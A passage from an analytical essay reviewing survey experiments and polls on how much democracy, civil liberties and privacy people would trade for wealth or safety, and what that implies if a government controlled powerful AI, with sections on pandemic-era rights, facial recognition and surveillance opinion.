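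The court results best show the size of the economic effect. When a country met everyone's needs, respondents chose it more than half the time, even if its courts treated people like them worse than others. When people like them were poor in a country, respondents chose it less than 55 percent of the time, even if its courts treated everyone equally. Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that Americans' commitment to democratic principles depends on their material well-being.

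The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A country where the respondent would be poor is less attractive whatever its courts are like, so a fall in how often people choose it does not show that they care less about equal treatment. Showing that would require the gap in choices between countries with equal and unequal courts to shrink as the economy got worse. In statistical tests, the value respondents placed on each principle did vary with the economy, but Mortenson and Nisbet acknowledge that they can't establish which feature influences the other. Northwestern University's *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans’ commitment to democratic ideals* (2026) presents the result as a partial explanation for why the Democrats' warnings about democracy fell flat in the 2024 election. A study of 623 people choosing between invented countries is limited evidence for that explanation.

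The two studies also differ on whether people's stated beliefs predict their choices. In the American study, respondents ranked the features they thought most essential to democracy, and these rankings explained less about their choices than age and education did. In the 32-country study, people who agreed that democracy is the best form of government gave much more weight to elections than those who did not. Differences in the survey questions may explain the contrast, since someone can support democracy strongly without a settled view of which parts matter most. Neundorf and colleagues also found that people in financial difficulty gave the economy no more priority over democracy than people living comfortably did.

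People also excuse violations out of party loyalty. In candidate-choice experiments, respondents choose between invented politicians, some of whom propose to break democratic rules. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, found that such a proposal reduced an American candidate's vote share by about 11.7 percent, but by only 3.5 percent when the candidates' parties and policies resembled those in real elections. Only about 13 percent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over a violation if that meant voting for the other party, and supporters of both parties punished their opponents' violations more than their own side's. Voters were most lenient towards limits on public assembly and the expansion of executive power, which resemble the cheapest losses in the seven-country study. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, combined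 many such experiments and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but that an important subset of contests departs from this average. According to *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?* (2026), a review of research on Western democracies, most voters put party loyalty above democratic principles. If one party could claim credit for the wealth that AI produced, its supporters would have both money and loyalty as reasons to excuse its violations.

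### Indifference or misunderstanding?

People may give up checks on the executive for little in return because they don't know what these checks do. Neundorf and colleagues asked respondents to rate how democratic invented countries were. Elections and free speech raised the ratings considerably more than constraints on the leader did. Respondents apparently saw these constraints as marginal to democracy, so their indifference may not be a considered decision to trade them away. Ferrer and colleagues raise the same possibility about parliaments and independent courts.

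This explanation is incomplete, because Ferrer and colleagues asked respondents to choose where to live and never used the word "democracy" in their descriptions. A person who has never thought of courts as part of democracy could still want to live where the government obeys them. If misunderstanding explains the low figures, people must be underestimating how much their property, safety or vote depends on a court that can rule against the government.

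Some evidence suggests that people know more than this. Graham and Svolik found that the vast majority of their American respondents could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones, yet punished the expansion of executive power only lightly. But recognising a violation is easier than foreseeing its effects, and Americans may know more about checks and balances than people in newer democracies.

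Others may understand the checks and disagree with them. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes an experiment in Poland in which some voters considered any decision with majority support democratic, even if it weakened independent institutions. These voters did not strongly punish candidates who threatened democratic norms, while voters with a liberal idea of democracy were much more likely to reject them. Committed majoritarians see a court that blocks an elected government as an obstacle to democracy, so they may not need any compensation for losing it.

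Researchers could separate these explanations by telling half of the respondents what happened to ordinary people in countries where the government stopped obeying the courts. If that half asked for much more money than the others, the low figures would mostly reflect ignorance. This matters for any bargain over AI because people who misjudge what they are giving up have not consented in the same sense as people who understand it and prefer the money.

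### Keeping the ballot and removing the rest

Neundorf and colleagues conclude that electoral autocracy matches what many people say they want, because it offers elections and promises prosperity while weakening the institutions that limit the ruler. A government that controlled the most capable AI systems would therefore have little reason to cancel elections openly. It could keep elections and take control of the courts, the media and parliamentary oversight. In every country that Ferrer and colleagues studied, people gave these up for less than they required to give up elections.

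Elections would protect people in such a system only if voters could tell when they had stopped being fair. Respondents in the experiments were told whether elections were free and fair. Real voters have to judge for themselves, and the research that Neundorf and colleagues review suggests that their judgements are moderately accurate at best. People's views of an election depend partly on whether their own party won. Disinformation and living under an authoritarian government also distort these views.

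In the undemocratic version that Ferrer and colleagues described, citizens still voted, but the elections were "neither free nor fair". The compensation for elections in their table is therefore what people would want for a loss they knew about. A ruler who rigged the vote without being caught would not have to pay it. Free media and independent courts are among the main ways people find out about rigging, and people wanted less compensation for losing them than for losing free elections. If a government removed these protections first, voters might never learn that their elections had stopped being free.

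In May 2023, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared victory in Turkey's presidential election, which he called a "festival of democracy". There were widespread allegations that he controlled the media, the judiciary and other state institutions.

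## Do people give up more for safety than for money?

A government that offered abundance in return for control would probably promise safe streets as well. Two of the experiments on invented countries suggest that people can be willing to give up elections for safety when they wouldn't for money, at least when the danger is serious. A third found that crime hardly affected people's choices. The best evidence on the effect of sudden fear comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments openly asked people to give up rights in exchange for protection.

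### Giving up elections to escape danger

In 2023 Chu and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in each of six countries: Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Each person saw three pairs of invented countries and chose the one in each pair where they would rather "be born and grow up". The descriptions covered ten features, three of them political: how leaders came to power, whether people could speak and organise freely, and whether the leader had to respect the legislature and the courts. The others included national income, corruption, health care, how wealthy the respondent would be compared with other people there, and safety, which had four levels from "very safe" to "very dangerous".

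Elections and safety affected choices most. Respondents were 14 to 21 percentage points less likely to choose a country whose leaders came to power through unfair elections, a coup, inheritance or selection by a small elite than one with free elections. The gap between a very safe and a very dangerous country was 21 points, and the gap between being wealthier than most and poorer than most was 12.

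The researchers then compared countries that had a political safeguard but a bad outcome with countries that had the good outcome but lacked the safeguard. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often respondents chose the country without the safeguard. A negative number means they chose the country with the safeguard more often.

| Safeguard lost | Very safe without it, against very dangerous with it | Wealthier than most without it, against poorer than most with it |
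|---|---|---|
| Free elections | +5 | −4 |
| Freedom to speak and organise | +9 | −1 |
| Leader must respect legislature and courts | +15 | +4 |

The preference for safety over elections was small and appeared only at the extremes. A 5-point gap on this scale means that about 55 percent of respondents would choose a very safe country without elections over a very dangerous one with them, if the two were otherwise alike. Respondents were indifferent between a very dangerous country with elections and a somewhat safe one without them, and they preferred a somewhat dangerous country with elections to any country without them, even a very safe one. They were willing to give up free speech for a much smaller gain in safety, finding a very safe country with severe repression about as attractive as a somewhat safe one where people could speak freely.

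An error in the Japanese survey probably made the switch look slightly smaller than it was. Respondents who should have seen either "somewhat dangerous" or "very dangerous" saw both labels at once, and Chu and colleagues counted these descriptions as "very dangerous", although the mixed label sounds milder. By a rough calculation, more than a quarter of the "very dangerous" countries in the pooled data came from Japan.

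The wealth column doesn't show that people would refuse to give up elections for any amount of money. "Wealthier than most" doesn't specify a sum, and respondents may have pictured a comfortable salary. In the eight-country experiment, where respondents saw actual sums, the median urban Indian would have given up elections for about 46 percent of an average income. An offer of AI abundance would also differ from the one in the table, because making everyone rich would not make everyone wealthier than most.

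Respondents who had said that democracy was very important to them were less willing than others to give up elections for personal wealth, but about as willing as others to give them up for safety.

### Why one study found that crime did not matter

Neundorf and colleagues found in a 32-country experiment that low crime had no significant effect on where people wanted to live. Adserà and colleagues, however, found a large effect of safety in all eight of their countries. They asked respondents how many days in 100 they associated with being "rarely" or "frequently" afraid to walk alone at night. Moving from "frequently" to "rarely" added about 47.5 days without fear. In most countries each extra day was worth about 2 percent of the average monthly income, so the whole improvement was worth about 95 percent. In the United States and Singapore each day was worth 2.5 to 3 percent, so the improvement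 was worth 119 to 143 percent.

These values come from respondents' ratings, so they can be compared with the ratings-based compensation for elections. In China, the improvement in safety was worth about three times as much as elections. It was worth clearly more than elections in India and Singapore, slightly more in the United States, about the same in Mexico, and half as much in Argentina. Outside Argentina, then, the average respondent who expected to be frequently afraid would have given up elections for safe streets or come close to doing so, which fits the switch that Chu and colleagues found.

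Neundorf and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the one Chu's team found. Their sample included many high-crime societies, where people may have grown used to insecurity. They also described crime as a lasting social problem, which may not feel like an immediate personal threat.

The eight-country data partly support the first reason. Even within the same country, respondents who rarely felt afraid at night valued extra safety more than those who were often afraid. People may get used to danger, or those who care a lot about safety may arrange their lives to avoid it. But getting used to danger can't be the whole explanation, because respondents in Mexico and South Africa, where violent crime is common, still valued safety at a large share of their income. Both studies include the United States and Singapore, the two countries where Adserà and colleagues found the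 highest values.

The second reason is weaker. Being afraid to walk home is a chronic, everyday worry, yet it had a large effect in the eight-country experiment without any mention of an emergency.

Chu and colleagues blame the wording instead. They think "crime rates" is abstract to most people, and they note that the 32-country experiment had only two levels of crime, while theirs had four levels of danger. They reject the objection that "very dangerous" is alarming enough to sway anyone, arguing that a military coup or severe repression is just as extreme and that safety would still have had the second-largest effect if their scale had stopped at "somewhat dangerous". The eight-country wording was even milder and also produced a large effect.

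Wording therefore looks like the most likely cause. Respondents can imagine being afraid at night more easily than they can work out their own risk from being told that a country has high crime. A survey could test this by giving half of its respondents one description and half the other, with everything else the same. Until then, the 32-country result is a reason to doubt that falling crime figures alone would win a government much support, but only a weak reason to doubt that fear has a large effect on support.

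Evidence from outside the experiments also suggests that people accept limits on liberty more readily for safety than for economic reasons. Chu and colleagues analysed the sixth wave of the Asian Barometer, a face-to-face survey of about 1,200 people in each of nine countries. Interviewers asked which circumstances would justify emergency powers such as a curfew or censorship of social media. In six countries, including Australia, South Korea and Taiwan, people considered unrest or terrorism a better justification than an economic crisis or widespread corruption. In Cambodia, Indonesia and the Philippines, they considered security and economic crises about equally good justifications. The question concerned emergency powers, so the answers don't show that people would accept such limits permanently.

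Whether safety or money persuades people more depends on how much of each is on offer. A government can't offer more safety to someone who already feels safe. Income has no such limit, but extra income matters less as people get richer, while safety mattered about as much to respondents who imagined a high income as to those who imagined a low one. As a result, the extra income that people wanted in return for one more day of fear rose from about 1 percent of average income at low incomes to 2 or 3 percent at high incomes, and to as much as 5 percent in Singapore. If AI made most people rich, a promise of more money would do little to persuade them, but protection from danger would still appeal to them.

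### What the pandemic showed about fear

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) measured what people would give up for protection from COVID-19, using about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey of roughly 1,000 people in each of 13 countries from late March 2020 to January 2021. A longer questionnaire in spring 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea.

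Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 10, and any answer above 5 counted as willing. One statement was that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during "a crisis like the current one" to protect the health of society. Others were about relaxing privacy protections, letting the government control the media and suspending democratic procedures. In the first weeks, about 61 percent of Americans were willing to sacrifice their own rights, compared with more than 80 percent of Chinese and 42 percent of Japanese respondents.

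People who worried more about the virus were more willing to give up rights, but that alone doesn't show that fear changed their minds. Someone who trusts the government, for example, may both believe its warnings and accept its rules. To isolate the effect of fear, Alsan and colleagues used the number of COVID-19 deaths in each respondent's region that week. They controlled for lasting differences between regions, trends over time, lockdowns, the strictness of government policy, earlier deaths and people's opinion of the government's response. After these adjustments, a local rise in deaths should affect views about rights mainly by frightening people.

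The calculation divides the effect of local deaths on willingness to sacrifice rights by their effect on fear. The paper measures fear as "health insecurity", an average of people's worry about their own health, the health of older people and the capacity of hospitals, expressed in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above the average is more worried than about five in six people. A rise of one standard deviation in local deaths increased health insecurity by 0.073 standard deviations and the share of people willing to sacrifice their own rights by 0.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.8 by 0.073 gives about 11 points per standard deviation of fear, and the paper's figure, calculated before rounding, is 10.5. The effects were larger for relaxing privacy protections (12.9 points), government control of the media (17.4) and suspending democratic procedures (22.9).

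The paper's best-known result comes from a second method. In the longer survey, outside China, the researchers showed a random half of the respondents how an epidemic grows and overwhelms hospitals, which frightened them a little more than the others. From this difference, the researchers estimated that a one standard deviation increase in health insecurity raised the overall willingness to give up rights by 68 percent of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese respondent. For privacy, the figure was 83 percent.

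These percentages are less solid than the number of responses suggests, because they rest on the survey of about 13,000 people and on a large extrapolation. The information raised health insecurity by only 0.13 standard deviations, which increased the share willing to sacrifice their own rights by about 2 percentage points. The researchers in effect multiplied that change by eight to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, which gave 16 points, with a likely range from about 1 to 31. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to fear. Still, the researchers found that fear made people more willing to give up rights with both methods, which have different weaknesses. They found no such effect in the experiment on support for limits on movement, such as closed borders or orders to stay at home.

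Respondents to the longer survey also stated how many of every 100 expected deaths a policy would have to prevent before they supported it. The average was 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's phones. A one-standard-deviation increase in fear lowered these numbers by 11 and 14.

### Did people act on their answers?

People may say they would make sacrifices that they would not make, so Alsan and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour. At the end of the longer survey, they offered respondents information about a contact-tracing app developed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 47 percent wanted the information, and the same increase in fear raised that share by an estimated 22 percentage points. This shows interest in the app, but some of those people may never have installed it.

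In a separate survey, respondents decided whether the researchers should keep $1,000 or donate it to one of the civil liberties groups Privacy International, Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House. They knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen respondent's decision. They also chose whether the researchers should advertise petitions against compulsory vaccination, curfews and lockdowns. These choices correlated strongly with people's answers to the questions about rights, so the answers reflect real attitudes. But neither choice cost respondents money or put them at risk, as a protest or lawsuit could.

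### Willingness fell as fear fell

From the end of March to mid-June 2020, people became less willing to sacrifice their rights, by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. During those weeks, governments introduced lockdowns, cases dropped, and people worried less about their health. The link between fear and willingness to sacrifice rights stayed about as strong for the rest of the survey. It was weakest in Singapore, where a one-standard-deviation increase in fear was associated with a 4.4-point increase in willingness, and strongest in the United States, where the increase was 15.3 points.

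People who worried about their household's finances, by contrast, were equally or slightly less willing to give up rights. This is weak evidence that fear for one's safety moves people more than fear of poverty does. The questions were about trading rights for better health, never for income, so people with money worries had little reason to accept.

The decline suggests that people treated their consent as temporary, and the wording encouraged them to. The decline doesn't show that governments gave the powers back. Alsan and colleagues conclude that governments need safeguards to ensure that restrictions end with the crisis.

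People who had known a more repressive government were more protective of their rights. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans to give up rights. Germans born in the East became less willing to do so during the pandemic, relative to those born in the West. This counts against the idea that people who live without freedoms stop valuing them. However, families who fled North Korea probably disliked its government more than those who stayed, so they are a poor guide to what a whole population would come to accept.

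### Why poorer people were less willing

During the pandemic, disadvantaged people were less willing than others to give up rights. Respondents in the bottom quarter of incomes were 14 points less willing than those in the top quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although COVID-19 hit their communities harder. In the weekly survey, people with below-average incomes were less willing throughout the period in every country except Spain.

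Lower fear does not explain these gaps, which remained when Alsan and colleagues compared people with similar levels of worry. For Black Americans, they offer two reasons: a long struggle for equal rights has taught people what losing them means, and people who can't influence politicians through donations or lobbying depend more on their votes and freedoms. The second reason could apply to poor people anywhere, though the study did not test it directly.

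Lost wages may explain only part of the racial gap. Lockdowns cost poorer people more, since fewer of them could work from home, and the gap was larger for limits on movement than for privacy. But Black respondents were also about 20 percent less willing to relax privacy protections, which would not have cost them wages, and they wanted the tracking of infected people to save about 11 percent more lives before they would support it. The gap disappeared for the harshest measures, such as tracking everyone or arresting people outside their homes.

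Trust probably matters too. Supporters of the governing party were 4 points more willing to give up rights, and people who distrusted the media were 5 points less willing. As fear rose, the willingness of poorer and less educated people became closer to that of their better-off peers, but the gap between Black and white Americans widened.

Elections may follow a different pattern. Adserà and colleagues found that richer respondents valued free elections more, though the link shrank by more than half when they compared people within the same country. Richer people may defend elections but accept temporary rules when they trust the government to use them fairly. If so, the poor would not always be the first to give up a freedom.

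### If AI became the source of fear

None of these studies measured what people would give up if AI itself were the danger. An attack in which criminals used AI to shut down hospitals, or an accident in which an autonomous system killed many people, would resemble the start of the pandemic in that the harm would be sudden and visible, and a government could propose restrictions as the remedy. The pandemic results suggest that people would become more willing to accept monitoring and emergency rule within weeks. Chu and colleagues' results suggest that people would hold on to elections unless the country seemed very dangerous, but that free speech and checks on the leader would be at risk well before that.

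There are also reasons to expect a weaker response. Staying at home and sharing location data were obviously connected to a virus that passes from person to person. A dangerous AI system is controlled by relatively few people, so a frightened public might demand limits on the companies that build such systems and see no reason to accept limits on itself. People might also hesitate to accept protection that depends on the technology they fear, particularly if the government or company offering it also ran the dangerous systems.

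A government that wins support by offering protection also has an interest in keeping people afraid. Chu and colleagues note that authoritarian governments already portray democracies as violent and chaotic. Real protection can also be popular, as in El Salvador, where the government suspended some constitutional rights to fight gangs. The danger from AI might have no clear end, because each more capable system could renew it, so people's willingness to give up rights might never fall as it did after the first wave of COVID-19. During the pandemic, people could also judge the danger partly for themselves by following local deaths. The risk of an AI attack would be much harder to observe, and people might have to rely on reports from the authority that would lose its emergency powers once the danger had passed.

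## When do people accept surveillance?

The evidence on whether people accept monitoring comes from surveys about particular uses of cameras, personal data and AI, and these surveys rarely offered respondents anything except safety in return. Many people who reject monitoring everyone accept similar technology when a survey describes it as a way to catch a suspect.

### Police and military AI in nine countries

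The newest international comparison is the digital barometer of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. For it, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found various uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr) ranks countries by support for six police uses, including live facial recognition, monitoring of public spaces and crime prediction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports answers on six military uses. The table combines the two. Jungherr's slides show the police ranking but not the exact averages.

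| Country | Rank for police AI | Military AI, average of six uses | Analysing satellite images | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 5.39 | 5.50 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 3 | 5.15 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 4.65 |
| France | 7 | 4.97 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| United States | 9 | 4.88 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 4 | 4.83 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
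| Finland | 6 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 4.61 | 5.08 | 3.89 |

On average, people in every country leaned towards accepting military AI. The only rating below the scale's midpoint of 4 was Britain's, for a system that kills without human intervention. Americans ranked sixth in acceptance of military AI but last for police AI, which suggests that they are warier of AI their government uses at home.

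Comparing Taiwan with mainland China helps separate the effects of culture and regime, which the election experiments did not do. Taiwan holds competitive elections, yet its people supported police and military AI almost as much as the mainland Chinese did. This is some evidence that one-party rule is not the main reason for Chinese acceptance. But it is weak evidence about elections, because the Taiwanese also face a military threat that would make anyone more supportive of AI weapons, and accepting police cameras doesn't mean accepting an unelected government.

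Only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. The strongest predictor of support was how much people thought AI would benefit society. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support. Chinese respondents scored about 0.7 points higher than Americans on that scale, which would account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.5-point gap in support between the two countries.

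Perceived benefits also strongly predicted support for police AI, and Jungherr found that trust in institutions and concerns about security mattered too. People rated their agreement with statements that AI would drive economic growth, help governments manage crises, help parties communicate with voters and help humanity survive existential threats. If AI made a country visibly richer, more of its people would presumably agree with the first statement, and their support for police AI might also rise, without anyone proposing a bargain. The survey can't confirm this, because people answered it only once. Some people may expect growth from AI and approve of police using it just because they like technology.

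The national averages probably overstate acceptance a little because they leave out people who gave no rating. Those people tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more to machines that kill. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess any of the military uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

### Why acceptance is higher in China

*Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 6,633 internet users, conducted in August and September 2019, that shows which beliefs accompany the difference.

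| Share of respondents who | China | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept facial recognition in public | 50% | 37% | 39% | 35% |
| oppose it | 22% | 39% | 33% | 38% |
| think it increases security | 62% | 54% | 62% | 64% |
| think it increases convenience | 65% | 22% | 20% | 30% |
| think it increases privacy violations | 31% | 48% | 39% | 44% |
| trust their government institutions "a lot" | 61% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

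Chinese respondents were more accepting of facial recognition than British and American respondents, although all three groups were about equally likely to expect it to increase security. The Chinese respondents were more likely to see it as convenient, worried less about privacy and trusted their government more. Only 13 percent of them thought their government had ever used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, compared with 54 percent of Americans. Half of the Chinese respondents said they didn't know, which could reflect caution or a lack of information as easily as a good opinion of the authorities.

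Jin, Guo and Lu (2024), in *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries*, tested cultural, institutional and informational explanations for support of video surveillance and internet monitoring. They used World Values Survey answers from a much larger sample of 75,721 people. Cultural factors had consistent effects on support for both kinds of surveillance, whether or not people trusted their political system. The effects of institutional factors depended on the level of political trust, and those of informational factors differed between video surveillance and internet monitoring. The consistent effect of culture supports the cultural explanation, although here too people may have learned their values from their government.

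People may also accept surveillance they are used to. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States to rate three ways of monitoring traffic. In the conventional system, human operators watched camera footage. In the second, AI analysed the same kind of footage and officers acted on its findings. The third also used facial recognition to display offenders' faces, names and identity numbers on roadside screens. The table shows average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

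| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in Europe, the United States and China accepted ordinary traffic cameras equally. Adding AI lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and the United States but did not lower it in China, although the cameras recorded the same things. Europeans and Americans expected the AI system to be riskier and less capable than human operators, so part of their objection may fade if such systems work well.

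Wang and colleagues suggest that decades of exposure to traffic cameras created a shared baseline of acceptance. If they are right, Europeans and Americans could gradually come to accept AI monitoring in the same way as more of it is installed, without being offered anything in return. Their study can't show that this will happen, because they didn't follow anyone over time and they recruited participants through online platforms and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent each country's population.

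### Who is watched, and for what

The same technology can have the support of a large majority of Americans or only a small minority, depending on how it is used. *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,841 American adults for the Department of Homeland Security, which uses facial recognition at airports and borders. The table shows some of their answers.

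| Government use of facial recognition | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an adult victim of a crime | 82% | 4% |
| Identify a crime suspect | 79% | 6% |
| Screen large public events for suspected terrorists | 61% | 15% |
| Identify airport travellers | 53% | 17% |
| Identify people at voting locations | 37% | 42% |
| Identify people at protests | 33% | 39% |
| Identify people in public spaces such as parks or stadiums | 33% | 38% |
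| Determine whether someone seems likely to commit a crime | 23% | 47% |

61 percent of respondents supported screening events for terrorists, but only 33 percent supported identifying people in stadiums and parks. Both descriptions could refer to the same cameras, since finding a suspected terrorist in a stadium means scanning the face of everyone who walks in. The question also introduced all the uses as ways to "safeguard the American people", which may have raised support for all of them.

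Acceptance depends just as much on the target when the question is about online activity. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 American citizens, 75 percent accepted government monitoring of suspected terrorists online, and 61 percent accepted it for citizens of hostile countries. Only 24 percent accepted the monitoring of "U.S. citizens". Yet 54 percent accepted it for politicians, 40 percent for gun owners and 34 percent for people who attend protests, and nearly all members of these groups are citizens. Respondents apparently took "U.S. citizens" to mean themselves and the other labels to mean somebody else. A government can exploit this by announcing that it will watch a disliked group, and it usually decides for itself who counts as a suspect.

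Predictions about individuals meet the most resistance. In a British-style deliberation, in which people from different backgrounds discuss a policy before they judge it, participants might have been expected to reject every kind of police AI. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries*

(2026) reports that participants in a deliberation objected most to AI that scores how likely a particular person is to offend. They generally accepted live facial recognition under certain conditions, and they did not object in principle to software that predicts where crime will occur. But they worried that such predictions would send more officers to neighbourhoods that police already patrol heavily, and that the resulting arrests would feed the next predictions.

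People express more support for police AI when questions are general than when they are specific. In Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025), more than 60 percent of British respondents backed police AI, and many also called for more oversight. Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* describes a 2024 survey of ten European countries by IE University in Madrid, in which Spain was among the countries with the most opposition. In the 2026 barometer, Spain was the most favourable of the six European countries. Spain's position changed so much between questionnaires that these rankings are weak evidence about national character.

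Across 251 studies, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) found that people are more sceptical of AI when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, and that their view depends partly on how much they trust the institution using it.

### Consent that depends on a court

YouGov asked Americans when the government could monitor thirteen kinds of information about a citizen, from emails to location data. For eleven of them, 51 to 61 percent said only while investigating that person for a crime, and no more than 9 percent said it was always acceptable. Boudreaux and colleagues likewise found that 82 percent thought it important for the government to get a court order for certain uses of facial recognition.

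A court order protects people only if judges can refuse it and the government obeys them. In the seven-country experiment by Ferrer and colleagues, people required much less income to accept a government that ignored court rulings than to give up elections. Someone could agree to surveillance because a judge controls it, and later accept a government that ignores judges in return for a modest sum. No survey has asked the same people about both choices.

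Support for directly trading privacy for safety is lower and less stable. In June 2026, 34 percent of YouGov's respondents said they would sacrifice more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, 38 percent would not and 28 percent were unsure. In an earlier poll, YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance*, 42 percent would and 33 percent would not. Support was lower when YouGov did not promise a result. In the same 2026 survey, only 20 percent said collecting Americans' phone and internet data was justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime, and 59 percent called it an unnecessary intrusion.

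### American polls during the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred the model. Three organisations with an interest in technology policy commissioned polls while the dispute was in the news.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, hired Morning Consult to poll 1,976 adults on 25 February. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 70 percent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Fifty-four percent called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, while 30 percent considered it necessary for safety. The 70 percent figure probably overstates how strongly people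 feel, because people tend to agree with statements in polls and this one invoked the constitution. The 54 percent figure is a better guide because respondents chose between two positions.

Morning Consult also polled 2,200 adults in early March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 76 percent were concerned about unprecedented government surveillance. The title overstates support for limits on surveillance. In the full results (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), 57 percent supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, 26 percent opposed them and 17 percent were unsure. At least about a quarter of those concerned about surveillance therefore did not support the limits.

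The third poll, which the firm Data for Progress ran for the campaign group Demand Progress, covered 1,251 likely voters. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 66 percent opposed giving the government unrestricted access to AI to analyse citizens' personal data. The group's tables show that 37 percent of voters under 45 agreed with such access, compared with 25 percent of older voters. A single poll can't show whether younger people will become warier with age or keep their current views.

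Many people had only begun to form opinions when these polls were taken. In the ITIF survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. But opposition to warrantless monitoring predates the dispute. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which SecurityWeek reported, 44 percent of Americans opposed letting the government listen without a warrant to phone calls made outside the country, and 28 percent supported it.

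### What people accept for their own data

People's behaviour suggests that they value privacy much less than they say they do. In YouGov's June survey, 78 percent were concerned about the privacy of their personal information online, yet 45 percent had never used any of the five privacy tools listed, including private browser windows and encrypted messaging apps.

Field experiments show the same gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. Most students who received the offer gave genuine addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

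Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers at an American mall one of two gift cards. The $10 card kept purchases anonymous, and the $12 card linked them to the shopper's name. About half of the shoppers given the $10 card kept it when offered a swap, giving up $2 for privacy. Of those given the $12 card, only about one in ten swapped it for the anonymous one. How much people valued privacy depended heavily on whether they already had it. If this holds for government monitoring, people might resist a new system of surveillance but, once it was in place, give up very little to be rid of it.

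World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the largest real exchange of this kind. The company, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises with a spherical camera called the Orb and issues each person a digital proof that they are a unique human being. In many countries it rewarded people with its own cryptocurrency, which it launched in July 2023. It had scanned more than ten million people by the end of 2025.

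In Kenya, people queued for iris scans that earned them tokens worth about $50, and some 350,000 had signed up when the government suspended the scans in August 2023. Many said they had come for the money. An *MIT Technology Review* investigation of the company's earlier trials in several lower-income countries found that recruiters often failed to explain what data they were collecting. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered the company to stop collecting scans in 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying for scans because money could interfere with free consent, particularly among people in need.

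World's users sold a single scan to a private company and did not agree to continuous monitoring by a state. Still, the Brazilian decision raises a problem for conditional abundance, because if $50 can undermine a poor person's consent to an iris scan, an offer of lifelong wealth could undermine almost anyone's consent to far more surveillance.

### Indifference, resignation or ignorance

People may put a low price on their privacy because they don't much mind losing it. When YouGov asked what would happen if all their personal information online became public, 46 percent said it would be annoying at worst, have no effect or be good for them. Another 44 percent said it would be really bad or would ruin their lives. Indifference could explain the low prices for a large minority, but it doesn't explain why similar shoppers would give up $2 for anonymity in one version of the gift-card experiment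 and not in the other.

Other people may have concluded that resistance is pointless. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed about 1,500 Americans in 2015 and classified 58 percent as resigned, meaning they wanted control over what marketers learned about them but had accepted that they had little. People who knew more about how companies use data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for it, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain why people accept low prices for their data. In the YouGov survey, more than half of respondents thought the government was already monitoring Americans' calls, messages and location. Someone who believes the state already has the data would see no loss in agreeing to hand it over.

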